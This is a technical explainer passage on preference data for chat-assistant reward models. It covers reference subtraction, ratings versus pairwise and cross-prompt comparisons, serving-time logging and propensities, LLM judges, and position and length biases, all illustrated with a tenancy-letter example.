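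### Subtracting a reference score

Another remedy is to score a reference response to the same prompt and subtract:

r(x, y) − r(x, y₀).

The reference y₀ could be the response from the version of the assistant currently in use. Subtracting its score from the score of y cancels any offset. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic function of the difference is the predicted probability that people would prefer y to y₀. If the conversion scores 3.0 and its reference 2.9, people should prefer the conversion 52.5% of the time. If the tenancy advice scores 1.0 and its reference 0.2, they should prefer the advice 69.0% of the time, so the advice is the larger improvement despite its lower score.

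A single reference response may be unusually good or bad, so it is safer to subtract the average score of several. The references should also come from the same policy on every prompt. If they came from a weak model on some prompts and a strong one on others, the difference between the models would add a new offset between prompts.

This method would fix Meta's threshold if the developer wants to keep only responses that clearly improve on the current assistant. It would not help find prompts where the assistant fails, because a bad response scores zero when the reference is equally bad. Finding those prompts requires information about how satisfied people are, which comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot provide.

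### Adding absolute ratings

Absolute ratings can supply the reward level that pairwise comparisons leave undetermined. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between an item and an imaginary item with a fixed score θ₀. In the notation used here, and after rescaling, a thumbs-up has probability σ(r(x, y) − θ₀). The model learns θ₀ from the data and uses the same value for all items.

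Same-prompt comparisons place the responses to one prompt on a shared scale, but they don't relate those responses to the responses to other prompts. Ratings do, because they measure every rated response against the same baseline, θ₀. If 88% of ratings for the conversion are thumbs-ups and 38% of those for the tenancy advice are, the conversion scores about 2.5 points higher. If people also prefer that advice to an alternative 64.6% of the time, the alternative scores 0.6 points lower than the advice, which puts it on the common scale even though no one has rated it. Only one constant remains undetermined, because adding the same number to θ₀ and to every score doesn't change the predicted ratings or preferences. Fageot and colleagues set this constant by assuming in advance that θ₀ and all the scores lie near zero.

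On live traffic, the level set by the ratings includes prompt difficulty and the leniency of whoever clicked. It is useful for finding requests that leave users dissatisfied, but less useful for finding requests that the assistant could handle better, since a tenant may rate an answer poorly simply because they dislike the law it describes. Distortions in the ratings may also affect the scores within each prompt, because one network has to fit both ratings and pairs. A developer could reduce this risk by training r(x, y) on pairs alone, then holding it fixed while fitting a separate offset g(x) to the ratings. The developer could then use r(x, y) + g(x) for thresholds and r(x, y) for training the policy.

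Ratings and comparisons also complement each other when the budget for human judgements is limited. In simulations, Fageot and colleagues found that combining them could work better than using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system directed comparisons towards those items. The ratings screened out weak items using little of the budget, and the comparisons separated the strong ones, which tend to get similar ratings.

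Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, reach a similar conclusion for choosing the best few items from a large pool with thumbs ratings and pairwise comparisons. Their method, which they also tested in simulation, can use ratings early and comparisons later. They describe having made the mistake of valuing every reduction in uncertainty. Only ratings carry information about the average quality of all the items, so a method that makes this mistake will favour ratings, even though knowing the average does not help to choose between the items. Likewise, a developer picking the best response to one prompt gains nothing from learning f(x).

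*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, tested human ratings of chat responses, which neither of these papers did. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses, rated each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other attributes, and said which they preferred and by how much. Because the ratings and preferences covered the same responses, the team could compare reward models trained on each. All the models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

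The rating-trained models learned to predict the scores themselves. The pair-trained models used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the version with a margin that Llama 2's developers introduced, or a new "scaled" version,

L = −m log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where m is 1, 2 or 3 depending on how strongly annotators preferred the winner. A strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones, but the loss does not demand a gap of any particular size. The table gives percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 tasks. Its Chat-Hard category asks models to tell a great response from a merely good one.

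| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on five attributes | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Ratings on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Pairs, ordinary loss | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Pairs, margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Pairs, scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs, ordinary loss | 92.7 | 82.9 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs, margin loss | 93.0 | 83.8 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then pairs, scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 |

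Finally, extrapolating the change in the last model's weights raised its overall accuracy to 94.1%. The best rating-trained and pair-trained models differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of about half a point on a test of this size. Training on ratings first raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points with all three pairwise losses, so there is better evidence for combining ratings and pairs than for preferring one over the other.

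Wang and colleagues' ratings were much cleaner than thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback from live traffic. Three to five annotators usually judged each pair, following written guidelines, and each annotator saw both responses while rating them. Differences between the two ratings correlated strongly with the stated preferences (r = 0.90). But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so direct comparison can reveal some differences that are lost on a five-point scale.

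RewardBench does not test the per-prompt offset f(x), because each of its tasks compares two responses to the same prompt. Training on ratings determines f(x), but the later training on pairs does not penalize changes to it. A developer who wants to compare the final scores across prompts would need to check them against new ratings.

### The case for comparing responses to different prompts

Instead of adding ratings, a developer could ask people to compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. These cross-prompt comparisons would directly determine the relative offsets between prompts' scores. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue that restricting comparisons to a single prompt has no inherent advantage, and that cross-prompt comparisons also produce reward models that are better at choosing between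 responses to the same prompt.

Their theorem on label accuracy, described earlier, supports part of this argument. Let ξ(Δ) be the probability, rising with Δ at a diminishing rate, that an annotator picks the response with the higher utility when the utilities differ by Δ. Sun and colleagues show that, on average over randomly chosen prompts and responses,

E[ξ(|r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)|)] ≤ E[ξ(|r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)|)].

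The left side is the accuracy of same-prompt labels, and the right side is the accuracy of cross-prompt labels. The proof treats two differences between prompts separately. If prompts differ in how widely their responses' utilities spread, mixing them gives gaps at least as wide as the average same-prompt gap. Accuracy rises more slowly as gaps widen, so annotators gain more accuracy from the narrow gaps that widen than they lose from the wide gaps that narrow. If prompts differ in average utility, the gaps grow further. One step assumes that the difference between two utilities has a distribution of the same shape as the utilities themselves. This is true of the normal distribution but not of every distribution the theorem covers, so the proof as written is sure to hold only for the normal case.

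Sun and colleagues give accuracies of 67.5%, 72.5%, 77.8% and 84.3% for normally distributed utilities. These match their formula if the annotator follows the standard logistic rule and the difference in utility between two responses has a variance of 1, 2, 4 and 10, respectively. (They give 1, 2, 4 and 10 as the variances of a single response's utility, but those should be half as large.) If utilities have a variance of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' average utilities also have a variance of 1, cross-prompt pairs raise accuracy from 72.5% to 77.8%.

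Labels for cross-prompt pairs may be more accurate without being more useful, since many of them only record which prompt was easier. Sun and colleagues' experiments address this objection because each reward model had to choose the best of 500 responses to the same prompt. They trained the reward models on 40,000 pairs with simulated labels, pairing responses either within prompts or across them, and used the same language models and datasets as in their comparison of loss functions. They report that a Bradley–Terry model and two kinds of classifier all chose substantially better responses when trained on cross-prompt pairs than on within-prompt pairs.

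To find the reason, they then generated ten responses to each prompt and ranked them with the model that supplied the labels. When each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses, the reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the selection at all, and adding cross-prompt pairs helped greatly. When each pair consisted of the best and worst responses, cross-prompt pairs helped much less, though they did no evident harm. The average gap between responses in randomly chosen same-prompt pairs was close to that in the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data often contain responses too similar for a reward model to learn much from.

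Same-prompt comparison is weak when the two responses have similar rewards. With a reward gap of 0.1, people choose the better response 52.5% of the time, and it would take about 1,500 labels to be reasonably sure which is better. Responses to different prompts also differ in more ways, so each comparison can give the network information about more features. But when one response nearly always wins, labels reveal little about the size of the gap, as Sun and colleagues' own convergence result implies. If the conversion beats the tenancy advice 96.8% of the time, one more label on that pair carries about a seventh as much information about the gap as a label on a pair that splits 64.6% to 35.4%.

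Another solution suggested by the experiments is to make the two responses to each prompt more different. Cross-prompt pairs had a smaller advantage when same-prompt pairs were diverse, so a developer could get much of the benefit without asking anyone to compare responses to different prompts.

### Can people use one scale for every prompt?

The simulated judge in these experiments was an existing reward model with added noise. It scores all responses on one scale, whatever the prompt, and the chance of a wrong label depends only on the difference between the two scores. If this model learned from same-prompt pairs, as most reward models do, its offset for each prompt is arbitrary, and the cross-prompt labels partly reproduce these offsets. The new reward model could learn them without harm in the experiment, because it chose among 500 responses to one prompt, and the offset is the same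 for all of them. The results show what cross-prompt pairs can achieve when the judge applies exactly the same scale to every prompt.

To compare responses to different prompts, an annotator first has to decide what "better" means. The conversion is flawless but saves its user a few seconds, while the tenancy advice omits a useful argument but may help its user recover a deposit worth hundreds of pounds. An annotator judging by closeness to the best possible answer will choose the conversion, and one judging by benefit to the user will choose the advice. Written guidelines could settle on one of these criteria, but annotators would still have to estimate how good an answer each prompt allows, or how much each user stood to gain.

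There is some evidence that trained annotators can share a scale. In the dataset that Wang and colleagues extended, annotators' helpfulness ratings had a weighted agreement of 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. That figure covers many prompts, so the annotators must have used the scale in similar ways. But filtering can raise such figures considerably. Agreement on the preference labels rose from 0.49 to 0.84 when the team removed outlying judgements. Agreement also doesn't establish that a 4 means the same thing on an easy prompt as on a hard one, because annotators may all adjust for difficulty in the same way.

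Part of the premise can be tested directly. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are two responses to the tenant, and z is a response to another prompt. If one scale underlies all the choices, the log-odds of preferring y₁ to z, minus the log-odds of preferring y₂ to z, should equal the log-odds of preferring y₁ to y₂. For example, if people choose y₁ over y₂ 64.6% of the time and y₁ over z 70% of the time, they should choose y₂ over z 56.1% of the time. With about 1,300 judgements of each pair, the difference between the two sides of the equation would have a standard error of around 0.1 in log-odds. Passing this test would show that the judgements are consistent, but people could still consistently favour responses to interesting questions.

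Another problem is that differences between annotators add noise to cross-prompt comparisons. One annotator may value legal advice highly and another may find it tedious. These attitudes cancel out when both responses answer the same prompt, because they affect both equally, but not when the prompts differ. Sun and colleagues' model leaves this out because it treats annotators' biases as independent for every response, even when two responses share a prompt.

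On live traffic, cross-prompt pairs would also bring back confounding by difficulty. In the earlier example, style P was better than style Q, but the product used P mostly on hard prompts. If annotators compared random P responses with random Q responses from that log on the same scale, Q would win about 70% of the time. A reward model could correct for this only if it could recognise hard prompts from their text, whereas same-prompt pairs would favour P even if the model couldn't do so.

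## Obtaining and recording a second response on live traffic

The log contains one letter written for the tenant and the tenant's thumbs-down. To control for the difficulty of the question, a developer also needs a second letter written for the same tenant and a judgement of which letter is better.

The assistant can easily produce a second letter by writing two when the question arrives, sending one and storing the other. But the tenant never reads the stored letter, so the log contains no reaction to it and somebody still has to judge it.

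*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which draws on experience with Bing's system for placing adverts beside search results, explains when a developer can do without the reaction. An engineer can find out how a new image classifier would have performed on last month's images by running it on them, because the engineer has the correct labels and the rule for scoring errors. Replaying data in this way requires knowing every causal link between the change and the outcome. A developer knows them all for the unit conversion, where a program can check any answer. For the letter, one of the links is the tenant's reaction, which nobody can compute.

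Advertisers have a related problem when they measure an advert's effect. The platform withholds the advert from a random control group, but most people in that group would not have received it anyway, and their behaviour adds noise. *Ghost Ads* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) proposed recording each time the platform would have served the advert to someone in the control group. Analysts can then compare those people with the people who did receive it.

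An assistant could keep the same kind of record. Suppose a new version differs from the old one only on the 10% of requests where it searches the web. If the product logs whether the new version would have searched on each request, including those the old version handled, the developer can compare the versions on only that 10%. Detecting a given improvement then takes about a tenth as much traffic. However, the reactions to the two versions still come from different users.

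### Ways to obtain a pair

A comparison is fair when the same person judges both responses to the same prompt at the same time. The usual methods differ in how many of these conditions they meet.

| Method | Prompt | Judge | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses side by side | Same | The user | Same |
| Retry | Same, unless the user rewords it | The user | The second response comes later |
| User's edit | The user may add facts | The user | The edit comes later |
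| Stored response and an annotator | Same, if the annotator sees all of it | An annotator | Same, but after the conversation |
| A/B test | Same only if many users send it | Different users | Same period |

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) brought Chatbot Arena's side-by-side comparisons into programmers' daily work through a free extension for the code editor VS Code. The extension suggests two completions of the user's code, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing. Accepting a completion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. The extension randomises which completion appears on top and shows neither until both are ready, so the faster model gains no advantage.

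In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, and the extension served over 4.5 million suggestions, or about 390 for each vote. The median user took seven seconds to choose, which suggests that people looked at both completions. The resulting ranking of ten models had a rank correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and of 0.1 or less with most fixed coding benchmarks. Chi and colleagues attribute the differences to the realistic mix of tasks, so side-by-side choices in a working product may give developers information that standard tests can't.

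Inferring preferences from a choice among items already on the screen predates chat assistants. In *Optimizing Search Engines Using Clickthrough Data*, Thorsten Joachims (2002) reasoned that someone who skips the second search result and clicks the third probably prefers the third for that query. People tend to read a results page from the top, so the user has presumably seen the second result. This inference isn't possible when a chat assistant writes a single reply, because the user has no alternative to compare it with.

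Retries produce a second response without any special interface, but only for users who ask for one. Suppose users retry whenever the first response is among the worst 30% that the model would write for that prompt. The first response is then at the 15th percentile on average, so a new response from the same model beats it 85% of the time. If the product sends retries to a different model, that model will look much better than it is. A retry also doesn't establish which response the user prefers. Someone who asks for another joke may have liked the first, so the product should have users choose between the two.

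An edit shows exactly what the user wanted to change. If the tenant adds the inventory date to the letter and sends it, the edited version is probably better. But the assistant didn't know that date, so a reward model trained on this pair may learn to favour specific dates whether or not the prompt supports them. Nie and colleagues had Meta's annotators rewrite low-quality responses according to guidelines. An annotator who works only from the character description and the conversation has no private facts to add.

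Most of the comparisons in Meta's project came from annotators. In what Nie and colleagues call static annotation, annotators judge responses to real users' prompts from logged conversations, in place of the users themselves. In interactive annotation, annotators chat with a character and judge the responses to their own messages, but they do so as part of their job rather than out of a need of their own.

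Meta obtained the alternative responses by sampling from a pool of models or by having a model rewrite a response according to expert-designed instructions. If rewritten responses usually win, a reward model can learn to recognise the rewriting style. To keep the reward model from relying on features such as length or the number of emojis, Nie and colleagues discarded pairs that violated constraints on how much the two responses differed in them. This filter doesn't depend on which response won, so it doesn't bias the remaining labels the way dropping one side's wins would.

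An interactive session also needs a rule for which response the conversation continues from. When Meta's annotators compared two versions of the chat model before release, the next turn continued from a randomly chosen response, regardless of the annotator's preference. If it had always continued from the preferred response, the version that won the early turns would have produced most of the history for the later ones. A live product can hardly choose at random, because users would not want to continue from a response they had just rejected.

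A/B tests can also yield preference pairs. In *Combining A/A Data and LLMs for Improved Content Evaluation*, Shankar and Fiterau used a public dataset in which each reader saw one of several headlines for an article. They treated the headline with more clicks as the preferred response and the other as the rejected one, keeping only headlines whose click rates differed significantly.

A/B testing works for headlines because a news article has many readers. Reliably distinguishing a click rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2% takes about 43,000 readers per headline. The tenant's prompt has one reader, so an A/B test cannot label a pair of letters.

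Shankar and Fiterau also consider A/A tests, in which both groups see the same content. These tests yield a reaction to only one headline per article, much like an ordinary chat log. Their method trains a model to score well-received headlines higher, as a group, than poorly received ones. In a simulation that hid all but one headline for some articles, this raised accuracy by almost five percentage points when few true pairs were available. But the two groups of headlines belong to different articles, so a headline can be well received because its subject is popular rather than because the headline is good.

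### Which two responses to compare

Two letters that differ only in their greeting make a poor comparison. The tenant may have no preference, and we would learn nothing about legal advice from a choice between them. Pairing a sound letter with gibberish is little better, because everyone can predict which one the tenant will choose.

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, make this precise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label on a pair contributes the following information about the reward model's parameters θ:

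I = σ(Δ) σ(−Δ) g gᵀ, where g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂).

Here Δ is the true reward gap, and the gradients describe how each response's reward changes with θ. The factor σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) measures how unpredictable the choice is and peaks at 0.25 when people are evenly split. The vector g measures how differently the two rewards depend on θ, and is close to zero for the letters with different greetings. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses of similar quality whose gradients differ a lot.

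These aims can conflict. Suppose the reward is w times the firmness of the letter, and the true w is 1. Then the reward gap and g both equal the difference in firmness.

| Difference in firmness | Share who prefer the firmer letter | Information about w from one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64.6% | 0.08 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.44 |
| 6.0 | 99.8% | 0.09 |

The most informative pair is one on which people agree about 92% of the time. But when responses differ in several features, a pair can be both close in quality and informative. If one letter is firmer and the other clearer, people may split evenly, and their choices show how much weight they give firmness relative to clarity. This may explain why Sun and colleagues gained so little from pairs of middle-ranked responses, which were close in quality and may also have been close in content.

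PILAF, the method that Feng and colleagues propose, draws both responses from the current policy half of the time. Otherwise it draws one from a version of the policy pushed further away from the original policy and the other from a version pulled back towards it. A language model gives every possible next token, or word fragment, a score before turning the scores into probabilities. If h and h₀ are the scores under the current and original policies, the two versions use

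(1 + β)h − βh₀ and (1 − β)h + βh₀,

where β is the weight of the penalty on drift. For example, suppose the current policy writes "must" rather than "should" 80% of the time, the original policy chose evenly between them, and β is 0.1. The pushed version writes "must" 82.1% of the time and the pulled-back version 77.7%. Over hundreds of tokens, such small shifts can produce noticeably different letters.

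Feng and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and DPO. After a second round of data collection, the average reward was −9.80 with PILAF and −10.16 with ordinary sampling. The policy had drifted less from its starting point with PILAF, with a KL divergence of 25.0 against 35.2. PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. Generating a pair took about 1.5 times as much computation, because the pushed and pulled-back versions need both policies. But a reward model supplied all the labels and followed the Bradley–Terry rule that the theory assumes, so it is unclear how much human labelling the method would save.

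### A serving-time record

Suppose the product compares two responses on 5% of requests, and the tenant's request is one of them. The assistant writes two letters, A and B, and a reply, C, that asks for the date of the inventory. The product should save the following record at serving time, when the system produces its response.

| Field | Entry for the tenant's request | What goes wrong without it |
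|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | Standing instructions, earlier turns, the tenant's message, the lease and the retrieved web page on deposit law | A letter that correctly cites the lease looks as if it invented the clause |
| Model version and sampling settings | Version 41, temperature 0.8, limit of 600 tokens | Developers cannot distinguish a difference between models from chance variation within one model |
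| All candidates | The full texts of A, B and C | Nobody can judge C later or check whether the selection rule tends to drop clarifying questions |
| Responses shown, and their order | B on the left, A on the right | A habit of picking the left-hand response looks like a preference for its content |
| Propensity | 5% × 40% × 50% = 1% | Average results describe the requests that the system chose to compare, not all requests |
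| The user's choice | A, after 48 seconds | The pair has no label |

The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. The prompt field should contain the text of a web page, not just its address, because the page may change. If a safety filter removed a candidate, the record should include that decision, or the filter's effects will look like the model's own behavior.

Copilot Arena also logs how long each model took, the length of each completion and an anonymous user ID. The ID lets developers check whether a few frequent users supply most of the votes. The delay helps explain missing votes, since Chi and colleagues found that people accept fewer completions when they wait longer.

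### What propensities are for

The propensity is the probability that the system, following its rules, would show this pair in this order. In the example, the system compares responses on 5% of requests, picks A and B from the three possible pairs 40% of the time, and puts B on the left 50% of the time.

A Bradley–Terry reward model can learn from a pair without its propensity, the probability that the system would select that pair, because the user's choice is valid however the pair was selected. The propensity matters when a developer wants to generalise from the recorded pairs to all traffic. Suppose half of 10,000 requests are easy and half are hard, and the system compares the new version with the old on 10% of the easy requests but only 1% of the hard ones. Users prefer the new version in 250 of 500 easy comparisons and 35 of 50 hard ones, so its overall win rate in the log is 285 out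 of 550, or 51.8%.

Each easy comparison stands for ten requests and each hard one for 100. Reweighting gives the new version (250 × 10 + 35 × 100) / 10,000, or 60%, which is the correct average for an equal mix of easy and hard requests. The general formula, which Bottou and colleagues use for adverts, is

estimate = (1/n) Σ zᵢ p*(i) / p(i),

where zᵢ is the outcome of record i, p(i) is its probability under the rules in force at the time, and p*(i) is its probability under the rules that interest the developer. The method can also predict how a different rule for selecting responses would have performed, as long as the actual rule sometimes made the same selections. If the product never runs comparisons on legal questions, their propensity is zero, and no weight can recover the tenants' preferences. The system therefore has to randomise on purpose.

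Reweighting also adds noise. In the example, the 50 hard comparisons determine half of the estimate, and its standard error is about 3.4 percentage points. If the same 550 comparisons were split evenly between easy and hard requests, it would be about 2.0. Bottou and colleagues limit the noise by dropping records with very large weights, and calculate a bound on the resulting error. They got consistent results with a cut-off at the fifth-largest weight. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, apply the idea to training. They prove error bounds that account for the variance of the weighted estimate and derive a learning method from them, so that a policy is not chosen just because a few heavily weighted records happened to turn out well.

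The weights are especially unstable for whole chat responses. If a model assigns each token of a 300-token response an average probability of 0.70 (geometric mean), the whole response has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷. A new model that raises the average to 0.72 makes the response about 4,700 times as likely, and its weight increases by the same factor.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Bandit Feedback Pull Continual LLM-Recommender Updates Off Target*, avoid this problem in a system that recommends products and films. They give each item a in a list of candidates a score s(a), the average log-probability of its tokens, and select it with probability

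exp(s(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(s(b)/τ),

where the sum covers all the candidates and τ controls how strongly the system favours the top score. If A, B and C score −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9 and τ is 0.2, their propensities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. These are true propensities only if the system really does make its selection at random with these probabilities. They also depend on the list of candidates, which is another reason to store all of them. For a chat assistant, they would correct for the selection among the three stored replies but not for the chance that the model wrote those three in the first place.

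### When the user makes no choice

In Copilot Arena, a programmer who keeps typing without choosing a completion may dislike both, may have finished the line before they appeared, or may not have looked. The lack of a choice is evidence about quality only in the first case, and even then it doesn't favour either completion. The product should not record it as a tie, because the programmer may never have compared the two.

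Kim and colleagues treated silence as rejection when they repeatedly updated a recommender with GRPO. They gave a reward of +1 for an item that had received a positive response and −1 for one that had received none. In later rounds, the model reproduced the well-received items almost 60% of the time and nearly stopped recommending the others, some of which may have been good recommendations that users overlooked.

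When a user chooses neither response, it is safer to record that as a separate outcome, along with whether both responses finished loading and how long they stayed on screen. The developer can then leave these pairs out of training and still measure how often users make a choice for each kind of request. If users abandon comparisons mainly on long legal answers, the remaining preferences will come mostly from shorter answers.

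### Generating the second response later

A developer who stored only one response could generate another from the log a month later. This would work well for the unit conversion, but a new web search could change the prompt for the tenancy dispute, and the developer may also have replaced the model by then. If every logged response comes from the old model and every regenerated one from its successor, the reward model can learn to tell the two models apart without learning what makes advice good.

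A complete serving-time record prevents part of this. If the retrieved page and the lease were saved as text, a current model can write another letter from the same facts, and an annotator can compare the two letters. Meta's static annotation works roughly this way, and it suits chat characters because their replies depend mostly on the conversation. But an assistant that books appointments or edits files can't repeat the task later unless the developer also saved the state of the calendar or the files.

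Replay also fails after one turn. If the assistant showed reply C, the tenant's next message might be "3 May". That message would make no sense after letter A, so the log can't be used to tell how the conversation would have continued from letter A. A language model could play the tenant, but the developer would be testing the assistant on an invented user.

Even within one turn, a new model that continues an old model's conversation will pick up some of the old model's habits. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that their reward model scored, yet the policy's average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns. Because of this copying, the comparison may understate how much the two models differ, which is one reason to prefer recent conversations with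 the current model.

### Computation, delay and privacy

Writing a second response to 5% of requests adds about 5% to the cost of generating text, if the two responses are equally long. Showing the responses side by side makes users wait for the slower one. If each response has a 10% chance of taking more than two seconds, and the delays are independent, users will wait more than two seconds 19% of the time. Storing the second response without showing it avoids the extra wait, because the assistant can write it after sending the first.

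Copilot Arena reduced the delay by showing fast pairs of models more often. It selects models i and j with probability proportional to exp(θᵢⱼ/τ), where training sets the θ values to minimise the expected wait and a larger τ makes the selection more even. The median delay fell from 1.61 seconds with uniform selection to 1.07 seconds. Slow models were compared with each other less often, but each model still received between 2,000 and 5,000 votes, which Chi and colleagues considered sufficient coverage.

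A second response also makes more work for the user. Two long letters take about twice as long to read as one, and a tenant who wanted a single clear recommendation may find the choice a burden. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that paired completions and slower responses make their tool unlike an ordinary coding assistant. Developers can limit the burden by asking rarely, but the users who answer may then differ from those who ignore the question.

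A full serving-time record is also far more intrusive than a thumbs-up. The tenant's record contains a lease, an address and an account of a legal dispute, and an annotator may read all of it. Copilot Arena lets users restrict what it collects, and under the strictest settings it can log the models, positions, delays, text lengths and vote without the code. Those data are enough to rank ten models but not to train a reward model, which needs the text that users voted on.

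Meta uses trained models and fixed rules to remove conversations that contain identifying information before annotators see them. This protects users but changes the sample. Conversations about tenancy disputes usually include names and addresses, so a strict filter would remove many of them and the reward model would learn little about them. Replacing the names with invented ones would keep more of these conversations, though an unusual dispute can identify someone even without a name.

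Users who agree to have their conversations stored may not expect a contractor to read private documents in them, such as a lease, so a product should explain who may read conversations before it asks for consent. When a user deletes a conversation, the developer should also delete the responses the user never saw, since these may repeat the same private details.

### Language models as judges

If a language model could judge stored responses as the user would, a developer could label every pair without showing anyone a second response or sending the conversation to an annotator. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested a related ability. They collected real conversations in which a user complained about a response, and kept only the complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. They excluded, for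 example, a complaint from a user who asked for a pasta recipe and only later mentioned being vegan.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each response twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. Another model assessed whether each revision fixed the problem. Gemini fixed it in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

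Don-Yehiya and colleagues next selected the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. They showed a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the original question and both revisions, but not the complaint. The judge preferred the successful revision in only 34% of the 215 cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 54% of the 274 cases from Qwen. It could also declare a tie, so it did not necessarily choose the worse revision in all the other cases.

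In the real conversations, the verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem may be unreliable. When a person checked a sample of them, agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the revisions counted as successes may therefore have fixed nothing, and the judge may have been right to reject them.

A second experiment had a more reliable ground truth because Don-Yehiya and colleagues introduced specific errors into responses to difficult questions, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. They also generated the complaints artificially. Agreement with the human check was 0.81. When only one revision had fixed the error, the judge preferred it in 54.6% of cases from Gemini 3 Flash and 80.9% of cases from Qwen. The judge preferred the original response to the corrupted one at least 96.6% of the time, so it could usually spot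 an isolated error, but it did worse when the two revisions also differed in other ways. An analysis of the changes suggests this was because the judge tended to favour stylistic changes, which made up a larger share of the changes in revisions made without a complaint.

Judges also failed more often on errors that a model could not fix by itself. Gemini 3 Flash, judging Qwen's revisions, chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without help and 72.2% where it needed the complaint. If this pattern holds generally, a model judge is least reliable on the requests where a user's judgement would add most. The study did not test how well people choose between the same revisions, because the annotators found the long, specialised responses too hard to compare. An annotator without legal training may do no better than the model on the tenant's letters.

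A developer can measure how often a model's judgments match users' preferences by having it judge pairs from live traffic that users have already compared side by side. If the model and users usually agree about casual conversation but not about legal advice, the model can label the stored pairs of casual conversation while users or housing lawyers judge the legal ones. Showing the model the user's later messages might also help, but those messages respond to the answer the user saw. If a tenant complained that a letter ignored a clause in the lease, the model can check both versions of the letter for that clause, but it has no complaint from the tenant about errors in the version the tenant didn't see.

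## Biases that same-prompt comparison does not remove

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels only what the responses have in common. If one letter to the landlord is longer than the other, or more flattering to the tenant, any influence that difference has on the judge becomes part of the reward.

Let q(x, y) now stand for the quality the developer wants, not for everything that judges happen to like. Let a(y) be some other feature of the response, such as its length in hundreds of words, and let b be the weight that judges give it. Then

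log-odds of preferring y₁ = q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂) + b[a(y₁) − a(y₂)].

If y₁ is better by 0.6 but y₂ is 150 words longer and b is 0.4 per 100 words, the two effects cancel and the judges split evenly. A reward model trained on such choices learns q(x, y) + b·a(y). Its accuracy on held-out pairs does not reveal this bias, because judges with the same bias labelled those pairs too.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies the bias. If β, the weight of the penalty on drift, is 0.1, the 0.4 reward from an extra 100 words multiplies a response's odds against an equally good shorter one by e⁴, or about 55.

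### Order on the screen

Some users choose the left-hand letter because they read it first. Suppose this adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing the left-hand letter, and being the better letter adds 0.6. Users then choose the better letter 73.1% of the time when it is on the left and 55.0% when it is on the right. If the product randomises the order, the average is 64.0%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.58 instead of 0.6.

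Position bias does much more harm if position is correlated with some feature of the text. If the product always put a new model's response on the left, that model would win 59.9% of comparisons between equally good responses, and the reward model would learn to favour whatever distinguishes the new model's style.

Randomising also lets a developer measure the effect, since the left-hand response should win half of all comparisons. If it wins more, the developer can use the recorded display order to fit the advantage c along with the rewards:

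L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + cs),

where s is 1 if the preferred response was on the left and −1 if it was on the right.

Language models that act as judges have order effects too. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) had each judge compare every pair in both orders and combined the results. It excluded GPT models partly because their position bias was so pronounced. A reward model that reads both responses together can also learn a preference for one position. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2025) prevented this by swapping responses and labels at random, as Meta's team did. Neither paper measured the effect of order on people.

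### Length, formatting and emoji

Judges may take length as a sign of thoroughness, and they are often right, since a letter that explains a deadline needs more words than one that omits it. In a public collection of about 700,000 preference pairs, Liu and colleagues found that judges preferred the longer response about 60% of the time. A reward model could therefore match about 60% of these choices by scoring responses on length alone.

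*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) tested a small reward model on pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response. The model ranked the preferred response higher only 24.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

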